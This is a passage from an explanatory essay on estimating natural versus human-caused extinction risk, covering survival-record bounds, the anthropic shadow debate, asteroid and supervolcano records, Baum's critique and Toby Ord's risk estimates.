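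The fixed-time model goes further, making observers impossible before time τ. The relative likelihood becomes e^(−μ(*t* − τ)), so only the years after τ count as evidence. If observers take exactly 195,000 years to appear, the useful record is 5,000 years long and the one-in-ten limit is about 1 in 2,200 a year. If they take the full 200,000, the relative likelihood is 1 for every extinction rate, so the record sets no limit.

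Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this model implausible because chance plays a part in nearly all biological and cultural change. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000, a species that needed a fixed 200,000 years would have the 1 in 485 million chance of survival calculated above. (They give 1 in 200 million, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) If we consider luck on that scale, we should also consider that observers might have appeared unusually early. There is some archaeological support for this. Modern human behaviour, including symbolic art, became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but parts of Africa have evidence of artwork and advanced tools from as early as 164,000 years ago.

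Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, objects that this definition of an observer is too loose. In his view, the only relevant observers are people who can understand the selection problem, and they have existed in any number for only about 50 years. A stricter definition makes early observers less likely, since someone has to invent writing and mathematics first. But the limit changes much only if the definition makes early observers almost impossible, and Turchin doesn't show that it does.

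### The anthropic shadow

Selection effects might also distort estimates for hazards that have left traces, such as craters and volcanic ash. The astronomer Ćirković (2007) made this argument with a simple model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, and Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) developed it further in *Anthropic Shadow*. The "shadow" is the set of past disasters that nobody could discover, because nobody would be here if they had happened.

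Suppose a planet has a 50% chance of a huge eruption in a given period, and its intelligent species has a 10% chance of surviving one. Of 1,100 such planets, 550 have no eruption. The other 550 do, and the species survives on 55 of them. Scientists will therefore find traces of an eruption on 55 of the 605 planets with survivors, or one in eleven. The true chance was one in two, 5.5 times as high. This factor grows as the eruptions become deadlier. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

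Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The calculation starts from a known chance of eruption and predicts what survivors will find. Scientists instead know what they have found and want to estimate the chance. Their own survival is also evidence, because it is more likely if eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that this evidence exactly cancels the bias in what survivors find.

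Suppose, for example, that the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1/2 or 1/10, and the chance of surviving an eruption is still 10%. Scientists know that their species has lived through ten periods, and they find traces of exactly one eruption.

| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Probability if the chance is 1/10 | What it favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The species survived all ten periods | 0.25% | 38.9% | The lower chance, 154 to 1 |
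| There was one eruption, given survival | 38.6% | 9.9% | The higher chance, 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.098% | 3.9% | The lower chance, 40 to 1 |
| One eruption in ten periods, if eruptions were harmless | 0.98% | 38.7% | The lower chance, 40 to 1 |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. Survivors tend to have had few eruptions, so even one in their past suggests that eruptions are common. But survival itself is much stronger evidence for the lower chance of eruption, and the combined odds are the same as if eruptions were harmless. Once scientists know that there was one eruption, the probability that their species survived it is 10% under either chance, so survival gives no further evidence about which is correct.

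Thomas also imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no extinction risk, both studying eruptions on Earth. Unlike Jack, Jill could have discovered that everyone on Earth was dead. But they have the same evidence about how often eruptions happen, so they should make the same estimate, and Jill has no reason to multiply hers by 5.5.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 essay by Toby Crisford, reached a similar conclusion and tested it with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If surviving were no evidence of which gun the player holds, switching guns for the next round would make no difference. A player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has about a 1 in 1,000 chance.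 A commenter objected that people must reason only from the cases in which they exist, but later withdrew the argument.

Turchin defends the anthropic shadow with a different example. Suppose there are 10,000 risky planets, each with a 1% chance of surviving to produce a civilisation, and ten safe planets that always produce one. About 100 of the 110 civilisations will be on risky planets, so most observers will owe their existence to luck. This is correct, but survival is still evidence of safety, because it reduces the odds that a planet is risky from 1,000:1 to 10:1. The odds remain high only because Turchin assumed so many risky planets, and he acknowledges that there are no data on their actual share.

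Thomas's argument depends on how people should reason about who and where they are, which is disputed. Crisford found that the anthropic shadow returns if there are very many inhabited planets and people compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history. The second assumption is hard to justify, since nobody can say what counts as the same point for an alien species.

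If Thomas is right, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues didn't need their four models. In their corrected formula, they take it as given that humanity survived long enough to produce observers, and count only the rest of the record as evidence. But surviving that long is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. When Thomas includes it, the likelihood is again e^(−μ*t), multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on μ. The original limits therefore stand, even with a fixed time to observerhood. Thomas's analysis is the better one, but someone who rejects it can still use the constant-rate model, in which the correction is less than a factor of two.

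The two approaches also produce similar estimates for cosmic disasters. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom estimated the rate of events that would destroy whole regions of space. They relied on how late the Earth formed to avoid a selection effect. According to Thomas, they found at 95% confidence that such events happen at most once every 2.5 billion years on average, while his simpler method gives once every 4.5 billion.

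The anthropic shadow matters more for the human-caused risk that a particle collider destroys the world. In 1983 Rees and the physicist Piet Hut argued that this was very unlikely, because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and Moon at higher energies for 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reply that no one could have observed a different outcome. If Thomas is right, that reply fails and the long record is reassuring.

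Turchin thinks that even a strong anthropic shadow would leave humanity plenty of time. If the Earth had a 50% chance of a sterilising disaster every 100 million years, the chance of it avoiding one for 4.5 billion years would be about 1 in 35 trillion, but it would still have a 50% chance of avoiding one for the next 100 million years. He worries more that a natural disaster may be overdue and that a small human action could trigger it. His main example is runaway global warming, which would be partly human-caused, so we can't rule it out from the record of surviving natural risks.

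### The short record since 1945

People have lived with nuclear weapons for only 81 years. With *t* = 81, the same formula gives a one-in-ten limit of about 2.8% a year on extinction from all causes since 1945, and a one-in-a-million limit of about 17%. At 2.8% a year, humanity would have a 6% chance of surviving another century.

This limit is high only because 81 years is a short time, so it is not evidence of a high risk. The formula would give the same limit for the risk from a harmless product introduced in 1945. If the yearly risk had been 1 in 1,000, humanity would have had a 92% chance of surviving those 81 years. If it had been 1 in a million, the chance would have been 99.99%. The two rates differ by a factor of 1,000, but survival since 1945 is only weak evidence for the lower one.

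The record since 1945 is more informative about nuclear war itself, because such a war could leave survivors who would know it had happened. Turchin considers typical waits of 10, 100 and 1,000 years for a global nuclear war. If these are medians, the chance of getting through 81 years without one is 0.4%, 57% or 95%, respectively. The record is therefore strong evidence against a 10-year wait, but it barely helps distinguish a 100-year wait from a 1,000-year one.

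Turchin favours 100 years because people living now would be surprisingly early if the typical wait were 1,000 years. This is a version of the doomsday argument, which treats people as a random sample of all observers who will ever live. Crisford notes that Bostrom rejects the argument because its conclusion depends so heavily on who belongs in the sample.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues need evidence from outside the survival record to show that nuclear risk may exceed natural risk. They cite President Kennedy, who put the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, even the lower figure gives an extinction risk of 1 in 3,000 for that year. This is more than four times their loosest limit on natural risk and over 250 times the tightest.

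But 1962 was exceptional. Spread over the 81 years since 1945, a risk of 1 in 3,000 averages about 1 in 240,000 a year. That is below the 1 in 87,000 limit for natural causes, though still above 1 in 870,000. Other crises would raise the average. It depends just as much on the assumption that one war in a thousand would kill everyone, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues only suppose.

For superintelligence, *t* is zero. Since e^0 equals 1 for every value of μ, the formula gives no limit on μ. Years of living safely with weaker AI systems don't count towards the record, just as years with dynamite didn't count for hydrogen bombs.

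### Premises needed to rank human-caused risk higher

A long survival record can show that natural extinction risk is low, but it can provide only upper bounds on risk. Showing that human-caused risk is higher also requires a lower bound on that risk. In a 2015 talk, Ord said that it is very hard to put either bound on human-caused extinction risk, but still argued that it is at least ten times the natural risk.

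The argument assumes either that natural hazards have not become much deadlier or that any increase counts as human-caused. It also requires estimates of how likely a human-caused hazard is to occur and how likely it would then be to kill everyone. These two probabilities multiplied together must be greater than the natural risk. The table uses the one-in-ten limit, 1 in 87,000 a year or 0.115% a century, to show how large the second probability would have to be. The probabilities in the middle column are only illustrations.

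| Hazard | Assumed chance that it occurs | Chance of extinction needed to exceed the natural limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large nuclear war | 1% a year | 1 in 870 |
| Large nuclear war | 0.1% a year | 1 in 87 |
| Superintelligence | 50% this century | 1 in 430 |
| Superintelligence | 10% this century | 1 in 87 |

These thresholds are low, and they are stricter than necessary because natural risk may be well below its limit. Many people who take either danger seriously will conclude that human-caused risk easily exceeds natural risk. But estimates of human-caused risk have to come from studies of nuclear winter, arguments about how AI systems would behave, or expert judgement. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would almost certainly be harmless can accept the whole survival argument and still rank asteroids and volcanoes as greater risks.

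## What the records of asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards show

Researchers can also estimate natural risk one hazard at a time. They multiply the chance that a hazard strikes by the chance that it would then end civilisation or kill everyone. They estimate the first chance from craters, volcanic deposits and telescope surveys. The second is much less certain, because no modern society has lived through a large impact or a super-eruption. Unlike the survival record, this method shows which hazards matter most and what people could do about them.

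### Asteroids

The damage from an asteroid depends mainly on its size. The damage descriptions below follow the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026). The intervals are round numbers, and the shares for the two largest sizes come from counts in NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025).

| Diameter | Typical damage | Rough time between impacts | Share found |
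| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20–50 m | Explodes in the air, breaks windows and injures people | Decades to centuries | A small minority |
| 50–140 m | Could destroy a city | 1,000 years at the smaller end | A small minority |
| 140 m–1 km | Devastates a region or continent | 20,000 years at the smaller end | About 45% |
| Over 1 km | Changes the global climate and threatens civilisation | 500,000 years | About 95% |

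Even smaller objects hit Earth all the time. The European Space Agency's *Newsletter June 2026* (2026) records a metre-sized one that struck in May.

A large impact would kill most of its victims far from the crater. It would throw dust high into the atmosphere, and fires around the world could add smoke. With less sunlight reaching the ground, the surface would cool, less rain would fall and crops would fail. The impact could also damage the ozone layer and let in more ultraviolet light. How many people starved would depend on how long the darkness lasted and how much food was in storage. Baum (2022) notes in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* that nobody has studied these human consequences closely.

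The search for large asteroids became urgent in 1994, when fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left marks larger than Earth in its atmosphere. In 1998 the US Congress ordered NASA to look for every near-Earth asteroid over a kilometre across, the usual threshold for a global catastrophe. Astronomers then knew of about 200, roughly 20% of the total, according to Astronomy (2025). By August 2025 they had found 874 and thought about 50 were still to be found.

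The search has greatly reduced the estimated risk. If an asteroid of this size hits once every 500,000 years, the chance per century is 1 in 5,000. None of the known ones is on course to hit Earth, so the remaining risk comes from undiscovered ones. In 1998 these made up 80% of the total, which gives a chance of about 1 in 6,000 per century. Now they make up about 5%, and the chance is about 1 in 92,000. If one such impact in ten would end civilisation, the risk from large asteroids is roughly 1 in 900,000 per century. The one-in-ten figure is an assumption, but even if every such impact did, the risk would be about 1 in 92,000.

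This fifteen-fold reduction came from astronomers learning that the asteroids they found would miss Earth, not from any change in the asteroids' paths. The calculation assumes that undiscovered asteroids are as likely to hit as the known ones were, which may be wrong because some could be in parts of the sky that ground-based telescopes cannot observe. ESA's *40 000 near-Earth asteroids discovered!* (2025) describes a planned space telescope, NEOMIR, that would watch the sunward side of Earth from the mid-2030s. The calculation also leaves out comets from the outer solar system, which can arrive with little warning.

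Asteroids about ten kilometres across, like the one that struck 66 million years ago, are much rarer. One impact in 66 million years is a chance of about 1 in 660,000 per century. This figure doesn't take into account the search for asteroids, and the largest ones are the easiest to find.

Astronomers know much less about medium-sized asteroids. In February 2026 NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, said the agency had located about 40% of the roughly 25,000 asteroids over 140 metres (The Washington Times, 2026). ESA estimates that about 30% of those between 100 and 300 metres have been found. NASA plans to find most of the rest with NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope. NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that funding constraints delayed the telescope's projected launch from 2026 to 2028 and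 raised its cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. It would then need 10 to 12 years to find them. Medium-sized asteroids could kill millions of people, but they are generally too small to threaten civilisation directly.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Early observations left a small chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032, somewhere along a band from the eastern Pacific through northern South America and Africa to South Asia. By 29 January 2025 the probability had reached 1.3%, above the 1% threshold for an international warning, and the United Nations formally notified all its member states of a possible impact for the first time.

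The estimated probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked in February at 3.1% according to the Global Challenges Foundation, or 2.8% according to ESA. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025), observations on 19 February halved the probability, and by 25 February it was 0.001%.

Astronomers expected this pattern. They can't measure a new asteroid's orbit exactly, so they calculate a range of places where it might be on the day of the possible impact. If these places form a line a million kilometres long that crosses Earth, and every point on it is equally likely, the chance of a hit is about 1.3%, because Earth is about 12,700 kilometres across. If better observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%, because Earth now fills more of the line. ESA gave this explanation while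 the probability was still rising. Once new observations show that the line misses Earth, the chance falls to zero.

A rise in an asteroid's impact probability is therefore a poor reason to expect further rises. In this example, the first set of new observations had a 41% chance of raising the probability to 3.1% and a 59% chance of lowering it to zero, which averages to the original 1.3%. If such forecasts are accurate, about 31 of every 1,000 asteroids that reach 3.1% will hit.

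After the danger to Earth had passed, 2024 YR4 still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon. By then it was too faint for any telescope except the James Webb Space Telescope, which observed it twice in February 2026. From these observations, NASA (2026) ruled out a lunar impact and predicted that the asteroid would pass 21,200 kilometres from the Moon's surface. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) gives a diameter of about 61 metres and rules out an impact on Earth or the Moon for at least a century.

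An object that size could have caused severe blast damage up to 80 kilometres away. That would be disastrous for a city but would not threaten civilisation, so the episode is mainly useful as a test of the warning system. One weakness it revealed was that ground-based telescopes lost sight of the asteroid in spring 2025 and were not expected to see it again until 2028. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) notes that small asteroids often fade before astronomers can observe them enough. If the probability of impact had still been 3% when 2024 YR4 faded, and Webb had not existed, governments would have had to choose between building a spacecraft they would probably never need and waiting until only four years remained.

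### Deflecting an asteroid

In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a small moon of the asteroid Didymos, at about 22,500 kilometres an hour. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about 33 minutes. ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026) reports that the Hera spacecraft has since reached Dimorphos and found a crater the size of a stadium. Hera's measurements should help engineers predict how a similar collision would affect other asteroids.

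A tiny push can make an asteroid miss Earth if it comes early enough. An asteroid heading for Earth's centre has to shift by at least Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, to miss. Changing its speed by two centimetres a second is enough if this is done ten years before impact. The change has to be 20 centimetres a second if it is made one year before impact, and about 2.4 metres a second if it is made one month before. These figures ignore how a small change in speed alters the asteroid's whole orbit, which can make an early push even more effective.

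DART showed that hitting an asteroid about 160 metres across with a spacecraft can deflect it. A one-kilometre asteroid has more than 200 times the volume, so deflecting it would require a much heavier spacecraft, many spacecraft or a much earlier start. No deflection mission is ready to launch. Finding the asteroid decades ahead is therefore the most important part of the defence.

Technology for deflecting asteroids could in principle also make impacts a human-caused hazard. Alan Harris, Carl Sagan and others pointed out in 1994 that anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth could push a harmless one towards it. Baum thinks this is unlikely because anyone who wanted to cause that much harm would have easier ways to do it.

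### Supervolcanoes

Super-eruptions are more common than large impacts, and people cannot prevent them. The standard estimate, by Jonathan Rougier and colleagues (2018) as reported by Baum, is that an eruption of at least a trillion tonnes has a probability of 6 × 10^−5 a year, or about one every 17,000 years and a 0.6% chance per century. At the rates used here, such an eruption is about 30 times as likely as an impact by an asteroid over a kilometre across, even before allowing for the asteroid search.

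Geologists have identified four eruptions of this size in the past 100,000 years: Toba in Indonesia, Oruanui in New Zealand, Aira in Japan and Atitlán in Guatemala. That count is consistent with the estimated rate, which would produce six on average.

Volcanic ash usually falls to the ground within days. The longer-lasting danger is sulphur gas, which rises into the stratosphere and turns into droplets that reflect sunlight for months or years. As after an asteroid impact, the surface cools, rainfall declines and harvests may fail. The cooling depends on both the size of the eruption and how much sulphur it releases.

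Toba erupted about ten trillion tonnes of material around 75,000 years ago and is the best test of what a super-eruption does to people. In 1998 the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose proposed that it had caused a sharp fall in the human population, and a climate model published in 2009 supported the idea, with simulated global cooling of 8 to 17 °C. Newer evidence against a near-extinction includes archaeological signs that people in India survived the eruption, and a 2021 climate model in which inhabited parts of Africa cooled by less than 4 °C.

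The Toba eruption is weak evidence about the effect of a similar one today. It suggests that scattered groups of hunter-gatherers could survive such an eruption, but they did not depend on harvests or imported food.

The whole series of eruptions is more informative about extinction risk than Toba alone. At Rougier and colleagues' rate, about 12 super-eruptions would have occurred in the past 200,000 years, and humanity survived them all. If each had a 17% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving 12 would be about 10%. The true figure is probably much lower than 17%, but the eruption record cannot show how much lower. It also cannot show how likely a super-eruption is to end civilisation, which Baum says nobody has studied.

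### Stellar explosions and solar storms

A nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst could destroy most life on Earth. Baum cites an estimate that explosions close enough to threaten the planet occur about once every 330 million years, or 3 × 10^−9 a year. He considers this the only natural hazard that present-day humanity could not survive, but its rarity keeps the risk very low.

Solar storms are far more frequent and far less dangerous to the human body. They are bursts of radiation and charged material from the Sun that can disrupt power grids, satellites and pipelines. The most famous, the Carrington event of 1859, disrupted telegraph systems, and a storm in 1921 was about as strong. Published estimates of how often storms this strong occur range from once a century to once every 500 years, or a chance of 18% to 63% per century. Some studies estimate that a repeat would cause trillions of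 dollars in damage and that recovery would take several years.

Stronger solar storms hit Earth in about 660 BCE, 775 CE and 994 CE. Storms like these could have very severe effects on a modern power grid, but researchers have not studied those effects closely. A superflare large enough to cause a mass extinction might occur once in 20 million years, although astronomers disagree about whether the Sun can produce one.

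### How people turn a hazard into a disaster

Baum argues that calling these risks "natural" is misleading because the word describes only the hazard, the source of danger. The harm also depends on exposure, which is who the hazard reaches, and vulnerability, which is how badly it harms them. People affect both, for example by building refuges, which reduce exposure, and storing food, which reduces vulnerability.

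Humanity's 200,000-year survival record is almost no guide to the harm a solar storm would do now, even though the Sun has probably changed very little. For nearly all of that time, a storm like the one in 1859 would have done almost no harm. Such storms became dangerous only when people built telegraphs and then power grids.

Another of Baum's examples is a small asteroid impact mistaken for a nuclear attack. He counted seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when an impact led to some kind of military reaction. None started a war, but even if each had carried a 10% chance of war, there would still have been a 48% chance of avoiding one all seven times. Solar storms can cause similar confusion. In 1967 one interfered with an American missile warning system, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming their radar before an attack.

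Such a war would be natural only in a very limited sense. Tracking every small asteroid would remove only one of many kinds of false alarm, while eliminating nuclear weapons would remove the whole danger. For most purposes it makes more sense to count this scenario as a nuclear risk. Counting it as an asteroid risk too would include it twice in any total.

People affect both how pandemics start and how they spread. They expose themselves to new viruses by moving into wildlife habitats and crowding animals together on factory farms. Medicine and public health reduce the risk, so it isn't obvious whether the overall risk has risen or fallen since prehistory. Baum notes that a lethal disease that could now spread worldwide might once have killed a single isolated population and left no archaeological trace. This supports Ord's choice not to classify pandemics as natural risks.

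Severe pandemics are also common. Baum cites an estimate of a 1.6% chance each year of a pandemic that kills at least 0.1% of the world's population, which amounts to about 80% per century. By one estimate, COVID-19 had killed 12.7 million people by January 2022, enough to pass that threshold, but it did not threaten civilisation. A pandemic that would threaten civilisation must be less likely, but nobody knows how much less.

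Hazards can also combine. Suppose governments were cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, and a pandemic or solar storm forced them to stop. Temperatures would rise quickly while societies were still dealing with the first disaster.

Human activity can also make a natural hazard less threatening. The next ice age might have endangered civilisation, but climate models suggest that greenhouse gas emissions will delay it by 30,000 to 500,000 years. The same emissions cause global warming, which is a much more urgent problem.

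Baum suggests that researchers might do better to abandon the distinction between natural and human-caused risks. His examples show that human choices influence nearly every natural risk, but the origin of a hazard still matters. Unless people deflect them, asteroids hit Earth at a roughly constant rate, which can be estimated from the geological record. No comparable record exists for engineered viruses or superintelligence.

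### The weight of a collapse

Baum's other argument is that most natural hazards are more likely to end civilisation than to kill everyone. How much this matters depends on how bad a collapse would be compared with extinction. For a catastrophe *c*, he defines the weight

w(*c*) = (expected long-term loss from *c*) / (expected long-term loss from extinction)

A weight of 1 means that the catastrophe would be as bad for the long-term future as extinction, and a weight near 0 means that its long-term effects would be negligible. If survivors have a 90% chance of rebuilding completely and a 10% chance of never recovering, the weight is about 0.1, assuming that permanent collapse is as bad as extinction and that the delay from rebuilding does almost no long-term harm.

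The total importance of a group of risks is then the chance of extinction plus *w* times the chance of a collapse that leaves survivors. The table uses invented probabilities per century. For natural hazards, these are 0.01% for extinction and 1% for collapse. For human-caused hazards, they are 1% and 5%.

| Weight of a collapse | Natural risk | Human-caused risk | Human-caused divided by natural |
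| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 1.05% | 53 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.5% | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 3.5% | 7 |
| 1 | 1.01% | 6% | 6 |

As *w* rises from 0 to 1, the importance of natural risk grows about 100-fold, while that of human-caused risk grows only sixfold. Natural risk grows more because, in this example, nearly all the danger from natural hazards comes from collapse.

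The ranking doesn't reverse, however. If human-caused hazards are more likely to cause extinction, natural hazards can rank above them only if natural hazards are more likely to cause a collapse and *w* is high enough for that difference to outweigh the difference in extinction risk. Baum says that some natural hazards may be large risks, but he doesn't claim that they meet these conditions, and he leaves the comparison with human-caused hazards to later research.

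Nobody has a reliable value for *w*. Bostrom and Ord think survivors would very probably recover in most cases, but Baum and colleagues were less optimistic in a 2019 paper. No advanced global civilisation has ever collapsed, so there is no direct evidence about recovery. The weight could vary with the cause, because a pandemic would leave buildings and libraries standing, while a nuclear war might destroy many of them.

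Robert Loper suggested in 2019 that solar storms could repeatedly cause technological civilisations to collapse before they spread beyond their home planets. Baum takes this as a possible reason to give collapse more weight. The idea is worth studying, but it isn't strong enough on its own to justify a high *w*, because the storms of 1859 and 1921 didn't cause a collapse and a society that understands the danger can protect its power grid.

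For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, a disaster that killed half the world's population would be about half as bad as extinction, whatever happened afterwards. Natural hazards could therefore be very important to that person even if they almost never threatened the species.

### How modern life also protects people

Baum's criticism weakens the survival-record bound less than it may seem to, because the bound concerns extinction and most of his examples concern collapse. A solar storm could disable every power grid on Earth and still leave billions of people alive. Such a storm would be terrible, but it would not require Snyder-Beattie and colleagues to change their limit on natural extinction.

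Modern people also have protections that their ancestors lacked. A disaster that killed 99.9% of people today would leave about eight million alive, probably as many as lived during the ice ages. People live on every continent and on many remote islands. They can store food, develop vaccines and track asteroids. Baum accepts that greater numbers, wider spread and better technology may have reduced the risk in some scenarios.

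He answers that these advantages could disappear when people most need them. He imagines a future society with no subsistence farmers, hit by a collapse that people can survive only by subsistence farming. Many people today still grow most of their own food, so our society is not in that position. But the example shows that eight million people who depend on supermarkets might be worse off than eight million hunter-gatherers.

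The protections probably outweigh the new weaknesses when the risk is extinction from impacts and eruptions, since a disaster would have to reach every island and kill people with very different ways of life. The balance is less clear for pandemics, because air travel connects so many of those places. For a collapse of civilisation, the new weaknesses may well matter more than the protections.

### Classifying risks by what they break

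Shahar Avin and colleagues proposed a different classification in 2018, which Beard and Hobson reprint in their anthology. It sorts catastrophes by which critical system they break, how the harm spreads around the world, and what failure of prevention or preparation allows this to happen.

A system is critical if disrupting it beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its present form. Avin and colleagues arrange these systems in levels, starting with the climate and other physical systems, followed by the body's cells and organs, then ecosystems, and finally food supply, health care and electricity. Harm can spread through air and water, through travel and trade, or through things that copy themselves, such as viruses, computer worms and dangerous ideas. Failures to prevent or limit that harm range from one person's poor judgement to a lack of international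 cooperation.

Six hazards show how the scheme cuts across the division between natural and human-caused risk.

| Hazard | Origin | System it breaks | How the harm spreads | Possible failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large asteroid impact | Natural | Food supply | Dust in the air | No deflection mission |
| Super-eruption | Natural | Food supply | Sulphur droplets in the air | No emergency food |
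| Nuclear war | Human | Food supply | Smoke in the air | A false alarm or failed diplomacy |
| Virus from a farm | Mixed | Human body and health care | Infection and travel | Too little testing of animals |
| The same virus from a laboratory | Human | Human body and health care | Infection and travel | Poor laboratory safety |
| Severe solar storm | Natural | Electricity supply | Connected power grids | Unprotected equipment |

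The first three have different origins but could all cause famine by blocking sunlight. Avin and colleagues therefore recommend considering them together. A way to produce food without sunlight would help after any of them, whereas deflecting asteroids and dismantling warheads each deal with only one. The two viruses have the same effects and spread in the same way, but they require different preventive measures.

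Prevention often fails because of institutions rather than technology. Avin and colleagues give the example of the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, where the authorities that supervised the nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. An earthquake and tsunami triggered the accident, but weak supervision had left the plant more vulnerable.

This classification is more useful for deciding how to prepare than the labels "natural" and "human-caused", because it identifies the systems that need protection. It doesn't provide probabilities, though, and Avin and colleagues caution that a measure that helps against several risks isn't automatically the best use of money. To decide how much to spend on emergency food, a government would still have to estimate how likely each cause of famine is. It could use craters and volcanic deposits to estimate the probabilities for the first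 two rows of the table, but it would have to rely much more on expert judgement for nuclear war.

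## How experts rank natural and human-caused risks

Estimates of human-caused risk come mostly from judgement, because there is no geological record of past cases to count. Estimators divide the danger into steps, such as whether people will build a technology and whether they would survive it. They look for evidence on each step and guess where there is none. Estimates of natural risk also involve some guesswork, but mainly about whether people would survive.

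### Ord's estimates for the next century

The best-known ranking is in *The Precipice*, where Ord estimated the chance that each hazard would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years.

| Hazard | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 |
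| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

The "other" row covers permanent dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments, according to the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*.

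Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that these figures were his subjective best guesses, and that he had kept them separate from the scientific estimates elsewhere in the book. He didn't expect readers to reach the same numbers, but he thought it would be almost irresponsible to call a risk "serious" without saying whether he meant one in a million or something much higher. In his caption, he warns that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower".

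Ord's total risk estimate already accounts for people responding to the danger. He expected near misses and other warning signs to make governments act, and he put the risk at about one in three if humanity mostly kept ignoring it. He also dated a catastrophe to when it becomes unavoidable, so if warming made a permanent collapse unavoidable this century, it would count even if the collapse came later.

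Ord's 10% figure for AI comes from multiplying two guesses. He thought there was about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that they would then lose control of their future. Someone who now considers the first step almost certain but agrees with him about the second would put the risk at about 20%.

The estimated risk from engineered pandemics is more than 300 times that from natural ones, mainly because of intent. Evolution favours germs that spread, and it favours deadliness only when that helps them spread. A weapons programme or a doomsday cult could design a pathogen to kill as many people as possible.

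### The ranking without AI

Ord's total depends heavily on AI, and his ranking might too. To check this, the table below combines his human-caused risks as if they were independent and compares the result with his estimate of 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks. Like Ord, it counts naturally arising pandemics among the human-caused risks.

| Human-caused risks included | Combined chance | Multiple of natural risk |
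| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 17.8% | 1,800 |
| All except AI | 8.7% | 870 |
| All except AI, "unforeseen" and "other" | 3.6% | 360 |
| Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage | 0.3% | 30 |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 10 |

Removing AI halves the total human-caused risk, but it still exceeds the natural risk. Even the three older dangers add up to 30 times the natural risk. If the estimates for all three were three times too high and the natural estimate were three times too low, their combined risk would still be about three times the natural risk, and the risk from nuclear war alone would be slightly higher than the natural risk.

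Ord's estimate for supervolcanoes, 1 in 10,000 per century, makes up almost all of the natural total. Given the 0.6% chance of a super-eruption per century cited earlier, his estimate implies that about one super-eruption in 60 would cause an existential catastrophe. If one in six did, natural risk would be about 0.1%, and the three older dangers combined would be only three times as large. Nobody has studied how likely a super-eruption is to end civilisation, so the higher figure can't be ruled out.

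The estimates for the older human-caused dangers are also weakly supported. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord said that scientists knew of no way for an all-out nuclear war with current arsenals to cause extinction, and that he had seen no solid account of how it could permanently end civilisation. His 1 in 1,000 estimate for nuclear war therefore mostly reflects doubt about whether the science is complete. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* questions whether other environmental damage, such as the loss of species, deserves the same figure, though its author admits having no real argument against it.

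Ord's ranking of human-caused risks above natural ones is robust if either engineered pandemics or AI is anywhere near as dangerous as he thinks. Without those two risks, the ranking is still plausible, but it depends on comparing small, uncertain estimates.

### Ord's later revisions

In the 2024 talk, Ord said that the risk from climate change had fallen. The world was no longer on the worst emissions pathway, and climate scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and the loss of a donor that had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace.

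Ord saw some changes that raised the risks from pandemics and AI and others that lowered them. COVID-19 had exposed weak institutions but also shown that scientists could develop a vaccine within a year. AI companies were racing one another, but governments had begun to take the danger seriously. The leading AI systems had also changed from game-playing agents, which pursue a goal, to language models, which do not necessarily pursue one. Ord gave no new estimates and said that none of his old ones had changed much.

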